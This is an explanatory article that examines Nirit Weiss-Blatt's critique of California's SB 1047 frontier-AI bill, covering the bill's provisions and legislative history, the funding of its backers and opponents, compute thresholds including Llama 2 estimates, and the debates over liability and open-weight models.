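# Nirit Weiss-Blatt's opposition to California's SB 1047 AI safety bill

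## What was SB 1047, and who is Nirit Weiss-Blatt?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill to regulate the most expensive AI models. It would have required the companies that train them to plan and test for catastrophes such as a biological attack, and it would have let the state's attorney general sue companies that did not. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February. Both houses of the legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

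Nirit Weiss-Blatt is a communication researcher who studies how the media cover technology. She regards the bill as a product of "AI panic", her name for public alarm about AI that she considers exaggerated and deliberately promoted. She wrote little about the bill itself, and what she did write is part of a longer argument about the money and ideas behind the campaign for AI safety laws.

### Which models and which harms

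The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version that both houses passed, applied to "covered models", meaning those whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and used computing power that cost more than $100 million at average market prices. Engineers call one such operation a FLOP and use the total as a rough measure of a model's scale. The bill would not have covered a very large model if the computing power to train it cost less than $100 million.

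The bill also covered some models made by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model on more data. Anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have become the developer of a new covered model, with the same duties. From 2027, a state agency would have reset the two computing thresholds each year, but it could not have changed the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation.

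The duties all turned on "critical harm", which had four heads:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carries out or gives precise instructions for;
- casualties or damage on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight, where the conduct would be a serious crime if a human did it;
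- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

A harm counted only if the model caused or "materially enabled" it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

This list does not include existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe, but that risk was part of the debate. In June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened its bill analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), with a statement by current and former employees of AI companies, who named human extinction among the dangers.

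### What developers had to do

The duties began before training, when a developer had to protect the model against theft and tampering, build the capability to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the company would test for an unreasonable risk of critical harm, how the tests accounted for later changes to the model, and when the company would order a shutdown. The developer had to publish the protocol, but could redact information such as trade secrets, and had to show the attorney general the full text on request.

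Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. The bill required "reasonable care", a standard from negligence law, rather than any particular test. One consideration would have been how a company's protocol compared with those of firms with similarly powerful models.

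The bill also required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2026, and a senior officer to sign an annual statement of compliance. Developers had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. Theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters set during training) counted as an incident if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Companies could not stop employees from taking concerns to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner, or punish them for doing so. This protection also covered contractors and unpaid advisers, and it applied to warnings about models below the thresholds. Operators of large computing clusters had to identify any customer who used enough computing power to train a covered model.

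The attorney general could seek a civil penalty when a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum was 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or about $10 million and $30 million for a model just over the $100 million threshold. The attorney general could also seek damages and injunctions. In July Wiener had assured critics that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its duties and a catastrophe followed, as Goldman (2024) reported in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*. The final text was broader, since it did not require prior harm for an injunction.

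Much of the later dispute was about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Weiss-Blatt and many others call them "open source". The shutdown duty covered only models and copies "controlled by the developer", so a company that had released its weights would not have had to switch off copies on other people's computers. The duty of reasonable care, however, extended to modified versions whether or not the developer controlled them. A company such as Meta, which publishes the weights of its Llama models, would have had to consider before release what others might do with them. The bill would not have banned open-weight models, but it would have made releasing them a more serious legal decision.

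### From introduction to veto

Wiener's bill was stricter in the spring, when the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed it in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The March version had no cost threshold, and it also covered models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations if they could be expected to perform about as well as models that reached that level. Before training a model, a developer would have had to determine whether it could rule out hazardous capabilities and, if so, certify this under penalty of perjury. The certificate would have gone to a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, which would also have issued guidance and standards.

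The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May. By July the bill included the $100 million threshold, but it still contained the perjury clause and the new division, and critics objected to both. Daniel Jeffries, the chief executive of an AI start-up, told Goldman that he had read every version and that "the essence of the bill remains the same".

The largest concessions came in August. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had written to the legislature that it would support the bill if Wiener amended it. On 15 August the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed a version with changes that Wiener had proposed in response to Anthropic and others, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*. The amendments removed the criminal penalties for perjury and the Frontier Model Division. A nine-member board took over part of the division's role, and enforcement moved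 to the attorney general. The amendments also narrowed the state's power to act before any harm had occurred and replaced a requirement for "reasonable assurance" with one for "reasonable care", according to Kohler's *All Eyes on Sacramento* (2024). Anthropic had also asked for the removal of the customer checks at computing clusters, but these stayed in the final text.

Some advocates of regulation thought Wiener had given away too much. Rob Eleveld and Jai Jaisimha run the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that had welcomed the bill in February. In *California SB 1047* (2024), they wrote that the tech lobby had turned "a watchdog into a lapdog".

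The last amended version dates from 22 August, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*. The Assembly approved the bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate gave its final consent the next day by 30 to 9 (tallies from the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*). The number of senators opposed had risen from one to nine, although the bill had become milder in the meantime. The most likely reason is a summer of lobbying. Newsom received the bill on 9 September and vetoed it twenty days later. In September 2025 California adopted a different law, SB 53, which requires large AI companies to publish transparency reports, according to Project Liberty's *From veto to victory* (2025).

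### Supporters and opponents

In California, a bill's co-sponsors are outside organisations that formally back it and help its author develop and promote it. SB 1047 had three: Economic Security California Action, the youth group Encode Justice, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The Action Fund is the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit led by the researcher Dan Hendrycks. CAIS receives money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources. Some EA donors fund work on existential risk from AI.

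The bill's best-known scientific supporters were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. Bengio called the bill "a bare minimum for effective regulation". He liked that companies would write their own protocols and that the state would not dictate the tests.

Other researchers opposed the bill: Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research group; Fei-Fei Li of Stanford; and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Their main objection was that it regulated models instead of uses, which would leave developers liable for what customers did. Li argued that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that its maker might have to shut down, and that universities would suffer most. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and the start-up incubator Y Combinator campaigned against the bill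 on similar grounds. So did some senior Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren. Lofgren thought that the science of AI safety was too young to legislate on, and that the bill neglected demonstrable harms such as deepfakes and discrimination. Wiener replied that other bills dealt with those harms.

The AI companies were divided over the bill. Meta told lawmakers that it would "deter AI innovation in California", as quoted in The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), and Google also wrote against it. OpenAI objected too, partly because it saw weapons and national security as matters for the federal government. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought in June that such regulation was premature, but after the August amendments the company gave the bill what Kohler calls "measured support". It is hard to describe the fight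 as one between the industry and its critics, or between effective altruists (EAs) and everyone else, though some opponents tried the second description. By mid-July, Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, had replied "EA just doing EA things" to a list of EA-affiliated supporters circulating on social media. Weiss-Blatt published her own version of the point months later.

### Weiss-Blatt and her record on the bill

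Weiss-Blatt has a doctorate and wrote *The Techlash and Tech Crisis Communication*. "Techlash" is a common word for the turn of public opinion against big technology companies, and her research traces how press coverage of them went from optimistic to pessimistic. She writes the newsletter "AI Panic", contributes to the technology policy site Techdirt, and posts on X as @DrTechlash. Most of these details appear in the author's note to her review of a documentary about AI, Weiss-Blatt (2026), *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*.

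She turned to AI in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and first wrote about how the press covered it. That April she published "The AI Doomers' Playbook" on Techdirt. "AI doomer" is her pejorative for people who warn that AI may end humanity. She argued that "instead of out-of-control AI, we have out-of-control panic", and she held the mass media largely responsible, according to the blog that carries her *7 Ways AI Media Coverage is Failing Us* (Weiss-Blatt, 2023). By the end of 2023 she was writing as much about donors and lobbyists as about the press.

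Weiss-Blatt has said little about SB 1047, and most of what she published while the bill was pending does not mention it. On 7 February 2024, the day Wiener introduced it, the podcast AI Inside released an interview with her, Howell and Jarvis (2024), *Follow the Funding of AI Doom*. Howell and Jarvis list topics including predictions of extinction, surveys of AI researchers and the funding of safety groups, but not the California bill. On 29 April, four weeks after the bill's hearing in the Senate Judiciary Committee, Techdirt published her long article "Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch". In it she accuses the movement of recruiting people with talk of global poverty and then steering them towards AI risk. She also writes that effective altruists lobby for "a strict licensing regime" and limits on open-source models. She does not name SB 1047, which contained no licensing regime. In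 a later article she traces the quoted words to the Center for AI Policy, which did not co-sponsor the bill.

She has no known newsletter issues or X posts about the bill from between February and October 2024. Reletter's directory entry *AI PANIC* lists 27 issues of her newsletter, "AI Panic", in about three years, which is less than one a month on average. She may well have commented on X, however, since posts there are easy to miss.

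That leaves one main text, "2024: AI Panic Flooded The Zone, Leading To A Backlash", which Techdirt published on 30 December 2024, three months after the veto. It reviews the year and covers much besides California. Weiss-Blatt presents the bill and the European Union's AI Act as two "cautionary tales" about what happens when lawmakers listen to doomers. Six sentences, next to a collage of critical headlines, cover SB 1047's backers, its liability provisions, the coalition against it and the veto. Elsewhere in the article she mentions that Hendrycks worked with Wiener on the bill, and calls it an attempt to imitate the EU. She concludes from both laws that fear leads people to support strict and vaguely written rules, which those who adopt them come to regret. As far as the published record shows, her opposition therefore came after the bill had failed. She expected the argument to return,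 and predicted that the next fight over AI in the states would be "intense".

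## What did she say about the groups behind the bill, and is it accurate?

Weiss-Blatt made three claims about the people behind SB 1047 in *2024*, her year-end article for Techdirt. She wrote that "EA-backed AI safety groups" supported the bill. She also wrote that Dan Hendrycks, who leads CAIS, put the probability of doom at 80 percent and later "collaborated" with Wiener to pass the bill. Finally, she called the movement against existential risk from AI "top-down" and said it depended on a few effective altruist billionaires, chiefly Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried.

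She never quite connects these claims. The sentence about billionaires concerns the whole movement and comes in her summary of 2023, before Wiener had introduced the bill. Most readers will still apply it to SB 1047, and she encourages them to. She takes several campaigners in turn, quotes each one's most alarming predictions, then writes "Next thing you know" and names the lawmakers who listened to him (Wiener, in Hendrycks's case).

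The 80 percent figure seems undisputed. It also appears in Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, which calls the CAIS Action Fund the bill's most important co-sponsor. Hendrycks's role in the drafting is less clear.

### Who wrote the bill

Other critics used stronger words than "collaborated". Dean Ball, in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, published by the technology outlet Pirate Wires, wrote that CAIS drafted the bill "in all but name" and that Hendrycks was its intellectual driving force. His evidence is mostly about access. He quotes Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for the group, who said CAIS set up the Action Fund after inquiries from policymakers, including Wiener, who wanted a body that could do more direct policy work. Ball also points to an older connection through housing. Open Philanthropy had given about $5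 million to the YIMBY movement, which campaigns for more homebuilding and counts Wiener as a champion. Of that, $500,000 had gone to the nonprofit California YIMBY by the time it sponsored one of his housing bills. Wiener may well have trusted people in this network before he took up AI, but Ball's evidence doesn't show who wrote which parts of SB 1047.

Wiener published an earlier bill, SB 294, in September 2023, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. It was an "intent bill", which announces what a legislator means to do and leaves the working provisions for later. Under a post about a Texas AI bill on Hyperdimensional, Ball's newsletter, one commenter insisted that Hendrycks had no part in drafting SB 294 and was not "heavily involved" in the co-sponsors' work on SB 1047. The commenter thought people overrated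 Hendrycks's role because many followed the bill through his Twitter posts. An online comment is weak evidence, and its firmest denial concerns SB 294, while Ball was writing about SB 1047.

The same commenter objected that the co-sponsor was the Action Fund, not CAIS. That is correct, but the two were closely linked. Hendrycks headed both. Ball names CAIS as Calvin's employer, while *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the three co-sponsors' joint press release, names the Action Fund. The release also lists a CAIS email address as the Action Fund's press contact. Weiss-Blatt's looser reference to "groups" is not misleading on this point.

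The fullest account from the supporters' side is a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author favoured the bill and relied on anonymous sources among its backers. It says the idea reached Wiener through several people. The blogger's former girlfriend explained AI risk to a state senator, and Wiener also attended discussion evenings on AI in San Francisco. The post credits the three co-sponsors with much of the bill's detail, though the blogger only "imagines" that CAIS supplied technical expertise. The one provision it traces to a particular group is CalCompute, a public computing cluster that academics could use to train models, which it says came from Economic Security California Action's side.

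Other supporters gave Wiener the main credit for the bill. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *In Support of SB 1047*, wrote that Wiener drafted the bill and then revised it in consultation with "pretty much every faction of the AI community". In the co-sponsors' release, Wiener described the bill as "crafted by some of the leading AI minds on the planet", which suggests that outsiders did much of the work. He told KQED that his amendments reflected advice from safety groups, academics, start-ups and Anthropic. Fortune (2024) also attributed the late changes to criticism from the tech industry, though Wiener did not concede every point.

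Anthropic's influence is the easiest to trace, because the company asked in writing for particular changes and Wiener then made several of them. The CAIS Action Fund was a formal co-sponsor, and there is general agreement that its people helped with the text, which is enough to support "collaborated". Ball's claim that CAIS drafted the bill may be true of the first version, but he does not prove it, and Weiss-Blatt did not repeat it.

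### Who paid for the campaign

All three of the billionaires she names helped fund CAIS at some point. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gives mainly through Open Philanthropy, which awarded CAIS $5,160,000 in November 2022, according to its *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, records two further grants in 2023. Its *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* lists $1,433,000 in February, including money for a fellowship for philosophers, and its *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* lists $4,025,729 in April.

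The last of the four grants, in October 2023, was for $1,866,559. Open Philanthropy called it an "exit grant" that would cover about one year of operations. The four grants total $12,485,288.

About four months before Wiener introduced SB 1047, Open Philanthropy had arranged to end its support, so it is hard to portray these grants as payment for the bill. But a year's money from October 2023 would have helped keep CAIS running until about the time of the veto. None of the four grants went to the Action Fund.

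Funding from Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, was more directly connected to the bill. He does much of his giving through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose 2024 list includes $1 million from him for CAIS and $1 million for the Action Fund. The Action Fund is also a grantee in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, so his total for the year may have been higher. His $1 million for the Action Fund was about twice the $490,000 that Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund* gives for the group's lobbying costs in 2024, a figure that does not separate California from Washington, where the group also lobbied Congress.

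Bankman-Fried's money came too early to fund the campaign for the bill. Companies affiliated with his crypto exchange, FTX, paid CAIS about $6.5 million between May and September 2022, according to FTX's bankruptcy filings. FTX collapsed that November and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later, so he was in no position to finance one in 2024.

Her description suits the other two co-sponsors less well. Encode Justice began as a group of teenagers, and by May 2024 its donors included Omidyar Network, America's Promise Alliance, the We Are Family Foundation and a Princeton prize for work on race relations, according to InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups. Omidyar Network is the philanthropic vehicle of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, so its money comes from a billionaire but not from effective altruism. In 2026, Encode's *Donate* page did list the Survival and Flourishing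 Fund and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on existential risk, but it gave no dates, so it doesn't show whether either was funding Encode during the fight over SB 1047. Encode refuses money from corporations and from executives at the leading AI companies, though it accepts donations from their ordinary employees.

Economic Security California Action seems to have had its own reasons for backing the bill. Astral Codex Ten calls it a "generic progressive nonprofit" that wants the public to share in the benefits of AI, and jokes that it "isn't part of our conspiracy". The blogger believes someone struck a deal to combine the nonprofit's wish for CalCompute with the safety groups' proposals. Neither this account nor Ball's names the nonprofit's donors.

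By September 2024 the bill had many more backers. The co-sponsors' release lists the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the service workers' union SEIU, the Iron Workers, the California Federation of Labor Unions and the National Organization for Women, along with more than 120 employees of leading AI companies. It would be odd to call organisations like these the creations of three donors. But they did not all share the safety groups' concerns. SAG-AFTRA's letter to Newsom was mostly about AI that copies performers' voices and takes their jobs, as Astral Codex Ten admits, although a later open letter from artists said more about existential risk. Ball noted that Encode Justice had recruited over a hundred of the union's members late in the campaign, and that some of them dismissed AI catastrophe altogether. He thought they would back anything that hurt AI.

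Opinion polls are also some evidence against "top-down". Opponents had commissioned a survey with heavily loaded wording, and the co-sponsors claimed the support of 77 percent of California voters. The most trustworthy result is probably from a poll whose neutral wording was agreed on by people from both sides. It found that Californians favoured the bill by 62 to 25, according to Astral Codex Ten. But the polls only show that people approved of the bill when a pollster described it, not that they organised to support it.

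"EA-backed" is therefore accurate for the CAIS Action Fund, unproven for Encode Justice in 2024, and apparently wrong for Economic Security California Action. "Top-down" is partly accurate about how the campaign started, since a small, well-funded network was working on AI policy before most unions took an interest, but it does not describe the coalition that asked Newsom to sign. In a December 2025 article, Weiss-Blatt made an exception for the protest group Stop AI, which she called a loose, grassroots body of volunteers, though she still described the field as often well funded by Moskovitz and Tallinn.

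### Did CAIS propose to ban models like Llama 2?

Weiss-Blatt writes that before 2024 CAIS had proposed to ban open-source models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, and that this would have outlawed Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023. The claim about Llama 2 can be checked by calculating how much compute was used to train it.

The source is a comment that CAIS sent in 2023 to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that had asked for advice on AI policy. A pseudonymous blogger, 1a3orn, quoted from it in a January 2024 post, which Ben's Bites (2024) reproduces. Weiss-Blatt's sentence about Llama 2 closely resembles one in that post. In the quoted passage, CAIS defines "powerful AI systems" as those that meet any of several tests, such as 10^23 FLOP of training, 80 billion parameters, or a score above 70 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam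 covering many academic subjects.

The word "ban" comes from the blogger 1a3orn, who judged that the Center for AI Safety's (CAIS) requirements for these systems would "effectively ban" anyone from publishing the weights. CAIS described the policy differently in its *AI Safety Newsletter #12*. It supported a licence for frontier systems and expected that open-source developers "would likely be unaffected", because current proposals covered only a handful of models such as GPT-4.

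This reassurance is hard to reconcile with the number in the filing. CAIS itself noted that 10^23 FLOP was roughly what it took to train GPT-3, a 2020 model. The newsletter also suggests that licensed companies might have to secure their models against theft, which they could hardly do while publishing the weights online. So the blogger's inference is reasonable, but Weiss-Blatt presents it as the proposal itself. Ball was more careful and wrote of "stringent regulations" that amounted to a de facto ban, though he misdated the proposal to 2024.

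As for Llama 2, Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes two ways to work out how much computing went into a model: from its design and the amount of training data, or from the hardware and the time it ran. The usual shortcut for the first method is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of one. The factor of six comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to update the parameters afterwards. Meta released Llama 2 in three sizes and reported training each on about 2 trillion tokens.

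| Llama 2 version | Estimated training FLOP | Relative to 10^23 | Shortfall from SB 1047's 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 8.4 × 10^22 | just below | about 1,190-fold |
| 13 billion parameters | 1.6 × 10^23 | 1.6 times | about 640-fold |
| 70 billion parameters | 8.4 × 10^23 | 8.4 times | about 119-fold |

Weiss-Blatt is right about the two larger versions of Llama 2. The smallest is slightly below 10^23, and none of the three reaches 80 billion parameters, although 1a3orn adds that some fine-tuned versions passed the MMLU test.

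SB 1047's threshold was a thousand times higher than the one in the CAIS filing, and the bill added the $100 million cost test. The legislature therefore voted on a much narrower proposal, perhaps because CAIS had changed its mind or because Wiener would not go as far. Weiss-Blatt does not say that the bill would have covered Llama 2, but she never mentions its threshold, and someone who read only her article could easily suppose that Wiener had adopted something like the CAIS number.

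The old filing still matters to how far open-source developers could trust the bill's sponsors. CAIS had wanted its threshold updated as algorithms improved, and 1a3orn took this to mean lowered. A state agency could also have reset SB 1047's computing thresholds, so a suspicious developer could have seen the bill's higher number as a first step toward a lower one. But the bill's test of training cost was fixed, so it would have kept cheaply trained models outside the bill however the computing thresholds changed.

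### Does it matter who paid?

Weiss-Blatt does not say what the funding is supposed to prove about SB 1047. She came closer in her 2026 review of an AI documentary, where she noted that the Center for Humane Technology had received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute for work on AI policy and messaging, and concluded, "That is not a neutral player." The CAIS Action Fund is plainly not neutral either. But a group's neutrality doesn't settle whether its bill is good, which needs a separate argument.

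Donors who fear extinction paid for staff to work on catastrophic risk full time, which probably helps to explain why California's most prominent AI bill of 2024 dealt with weapons and cyberattacks and left deepfakes to other bills. This funding is also a good reason to read the bill's text closely. Understanding AI concludes, after talking to both sides, that SB 1047 really could discourage companies from releasing large open-weight models. It then remarks that this is no surprise given where the bill came from, using the bill's origins to help explain a problem it had already found by other means.

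The argument is much weaker without that first step. A list of grants can't show whether 10^26 FLOP was a sensible threshold, or whether requiring "reasonable care" was too great a burden on developers. Donors who gave general support in 2022 and 2023 also could not have controlled clauses that Wiener rewrote in August 2024, partly at the request of an AI company. Some opponents made the funding argument more crudely than Weiss-Blatt. One writer at From the New World said that "unscientific Doomer billionaires" were paying the salaries at CAIS, and gave this as a reason to reject the bill, along with objections to its thresholds and to state action on national security.

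Ball had a better point about personal interests than about donations. While working on SB 1047, Hendrycks co-founded a start-up that might have sold compliance services to the companies the bill regulated. After Pirate Wires reported on the start-up, he announced that he would divest. Astral Codex Ten, which calls the accusation bad faith, says he gave away about $20 million of equity in an AI company. Hendrycks was also a safety adviser to Elon Musk's xAI. Weiss-Blatt's article mentions none of this, although a direct financial stake would have supported her case better than a foundation grant.

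The same test applies to the bill's opponents, whose financial interests were larger and more direct. SB 1047 would have exposed AI companies to lawsuits, and Jacobin's *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) treats that as the main reason the industry fought it. The socialist magazine blames the veto on an industry pressure campaign. Andreessen Horowitz, which campaigned loudly against the bill, had also invested in a billion-dollar AI start-up founded by Fei-Fei Li. According to Astral Codex Ten, neither Li's Fortune article opposing the bill nor the members of Congress who cited her disclosed this. The blog also names Ron Conway, a billionaire investor who lobbied against SB 1047 and had given $200,000 in 2021 to help Newsom survive a recall election.

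Each side accused the other of serving a handful of very rich men, and each could name some. On the supporters' side, an article in the newsletter Transformer was titled *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*. *California's AI Act Vetoed*, in Communications of the ACM, describes intense lobbying in both directions.

Weiss-Blatt examines the funding of only one side. She describes the opponents of SB 1047 as academics and "little tech" entrepreneurs whom the bill had caught off guard. That passage does not mention Meta, Google, OpenAI or Andreessen Horowitz, all of which opposed the bill. Ball, who was just as hostile to it, did list venture capitalists and Big Tech among its opponents. This one-sidedness is the most serious fault in her account of the groups involved, because if billionaire backing is a reason to distrust a campaign, it applies to both sides here.

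Motives are also harder to infer from money than either side assumed. The blogger behind Astral Codex Ten had every incentive to portray Conway as protecting his investments, but admits to not understanding why Conway opposed the bill. Conway had no more money in AI than many other people, and may have believed that the bill would hurt innovation. Likewise, Tallinn and Moskovitz may fund work on extinction because they think it could happen.

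The funding sources are now changing. In August, Pirate Wires (2026) reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had pledged shares to charity that could be worth well over $100 billion once the companies went public, and warned that much of it would go to effective altruist causes. In July, more than 1,200 employees of the two companies had signed a statement urging the White House to slow their employers down. If those employees fund the next campaign, its money will come from the AI industry itself.

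## What did she object to in the bill, and how did she read the veto?

Weiss-Blatt objects to the text of SB 1047 in a few lines of her year-end Techdirt article. She writes that the bill "included strict developer liability provisions" and that critics warned it would "strangle innovation", AI research and the open-source community, in California and around the world. A little later, summing up SB 1047 and the EU's AI Act together, she adds that "the bills are vaguely written" and ignore trade-offs. She quotes no clause of either, so readers have to check the final text to see what each objection might refer to.

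The dates partly support her account of the opponents as academics and "little tech" founders who were caught off guard by the bill and then built a coalition. Critics signed the R Street Institute's *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047* in June, after the Senate had passed the bill in May. Three open-source organisations, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), wrote to Wiener only on 8 August. But the bill had been public since February, and the three thanked his team in their letter for being willing to talk to outsiders. The coalition also went well beyond little tech. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) lists eight Democrats from California's congressional delegation among the critics.

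### Was the liability strict?

Strict liability means that people who cause certain kinds of harm must pay for it however careful they were. Under the ordinary rule of negligence, they pay only if they failed to take reasonable care, as an article on Lawfare, a site about law and national security, explains for AI developers. Suppose a company tests a model thoroughly, and a criminal then uses it for an attack that no sensible test would have predicted. The company could have to pay for the damage under strict liability but would not under negligence.

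SB 1047 used the negligence standard. It required developers to "take reasonable care" at several points and listed factors for courts to consider, including the quality of a company's safety protocol, how faithfully the company followed it, and how rigorously it investigated the risks. These factors would hardly matter under strict liability. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, called the bill a step towards the negligence approach he favours. Wiener had considered strict liability and rejected it. Another article on Lawfare found the bill's rules reasonable but argued that AI labs "also need to be held strictly liable", which suggests that the bill did not already do this.

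One clause comes closer to strict liability. It would have barred a developer from releasing a model if there was "an unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm, and it does not mention care. Read alone, it might apply to a company that had tried in good faith to prevent harm but misjudged the danger. But a court would still have had to decide whether the risk was unreasonable, and the surrounding clauses repeatedly impose duties of care.

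Weiss-Blatt probably did not mean "strict liability" in the legal sense. Her phrase was "strict developer liability", and a few lines later she writes of a "strict regulatory regime", where "strict" can only mean tough. Lawyers could easily misread her, but in the everyday sense she has a fair point. Besides the penalties, the attorney general could have sought punitive damages. The bill would also have voided any contract in which a developer tried to pass its liability on to customers, and required courts to disregard corporate structures that companies had set up to avoid paying.

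Supporters thought these provisions added little to existing law. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) argued that developers already owe reasonable care under tort law, so the bill largely clarified what that meant for the biggest models. Wiener told Lawfare that developers "can be sued today". They can, but Choi notes that a developer has a stronger defence today if someone else retrained its model and it then behaved very differently, because the harm was harder to foresee. SB 1047 would probably have weakened that defence, because it required developers to consider in advance what others might do to their models.

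### Vague wording and trade-offs

Her complaint about vagueness has better evidence behind it than she gives. Andrew Ng told an audience at Y Combinator that he "would have a hard time knowing" how to comply, Understanding AI reported. Choi, who welcomed the bill's approach, thinks "reasonable care" works well only when a community agrees on good practice. Software engineers have argued for years over what counts as reasonable development without settling it. Choi suggests AI may be better suited to the standard for doctors and lawyers, who are liable only if they depart from an established practice in their field.

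Careful readers disagreed about what the final bill allowed. Brookings thought the attorney general could sue only once a critical harm was imminent or had already happened. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, wrote that an injunction would be available whenever a developer failed to take reasonable care, and the text supports his reading. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) said the liability covered models that companies "directly control", but that limit applied to the shutdown duty and not to the duty of care.

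Some of this vagueness resulted from a concession to critics. The Frontier Model Division, the regulator in earlier versions of the bill, could have issued detailed standards. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reports that opponents disliked giving a single body that power. It also quotes one of them, Lengerich, who doubted that anyone could predict how "an unknown judge and jury in 10 years" would see a risk that no court had yet considered. The two complaints are in tension, since detailed rules from a regulator would have left less for a jury to decide. Wiener removed the division and kept a weaker provision for a state agency to publish guidance every year from 2027.

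Understanding AI gives the example of a truck, which a terrorist can turn into a bomb by filling it with fertiliser and diesel. Nobody would ban trucks for that reason. A language model that helps with cyberattacks may likewise help defenders even more, and it was unclear whether a company could cite that benefit in its defence. The August amendments didn't settle the matter. The bill's list of considerations for judging reasonable care didn't include a model's benefits. However, courts in negligence cases often weigh the burden of a precaution against the harm it prevents, and the list didn't rule this out.

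Weiss-Blatt goes too far if she means that the bill's drafters ignored trade-offs altogether. They exempted cheaper models, let companies redact trade secrets, and required developers to consider whether shutting down a model would disrupt critical infrastructure. But they left uncertain how much the benefits of releasing a model would count, which mattered most for open-weight developers.

### The dispute over open-weight models

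Understanding AI made a strong case for these developers in July 2024, before the last amendments. A company cannot recall a model's weights once it publishes them, and anyone who downloads them can train away the model's refusals to help with, for example, cyberattacks. According to Brookings, doing this to the leading open models of the time took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50. If the original developer might be held responsible for such copies, it is safest to keep the weights private. Even if its lawyers don't expect to lose in court, the chance of a large penalty under an untested law could be enough to deter it from publishing.

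The bill would have affected companies far below its thresholds. In a letter to Wiener published by the House Science Committee Democrats, Zoe Lofgren pointed out that small firms have advanced models because bigger ones give them away. She thought developers liable for misuse would "stop releasing open-source models". A start-up with no duties under SB 1047 could therefore have lost access to future versions of the model its product depended on, even though Brookings was right that Andreessen Horowitz and others had misdescribed who would have to comply.

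Any effect on open models would have come later, if at all. Meta's largest model that summer, the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, well under half of the bill's threshold. Understanding AI expected the next generation to pass the threshold, and predicted that the strongest models would be closed and the open ones much weaker. Even the R Street letter, which called the bill a "gradual legislated phasing out" of open-source AI at the frontier, accepted that it would not ban any existing open model. Weiss-Blatt's phrase "around the world" is more plausible than it sounds, because the bill would have applied to any company doing business in California, as the Center for AI Safety told its readers.

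*Setting the Record Straight*, the campaigners' reply to the House Democrats, described protecting start-ups and open source as one of the bill's goals. The campaigners could point to several amendments. Fei-Fei Li had argued that the shutdown duty would kill open source. She had some grounds for this in the June version, which limited the duty to copies "controlled by a developer" in one place but covered the original model without that limit in another. The final text applied the limit to both. Wiener also dealt with a flaw in the May version, under which someone could alter another company's model indefinitely and leave that company responsible. In the final bill, anyone who spent enough on fine-tuning became the new developer. The open-source community would also have had a seat on the nine-member board.

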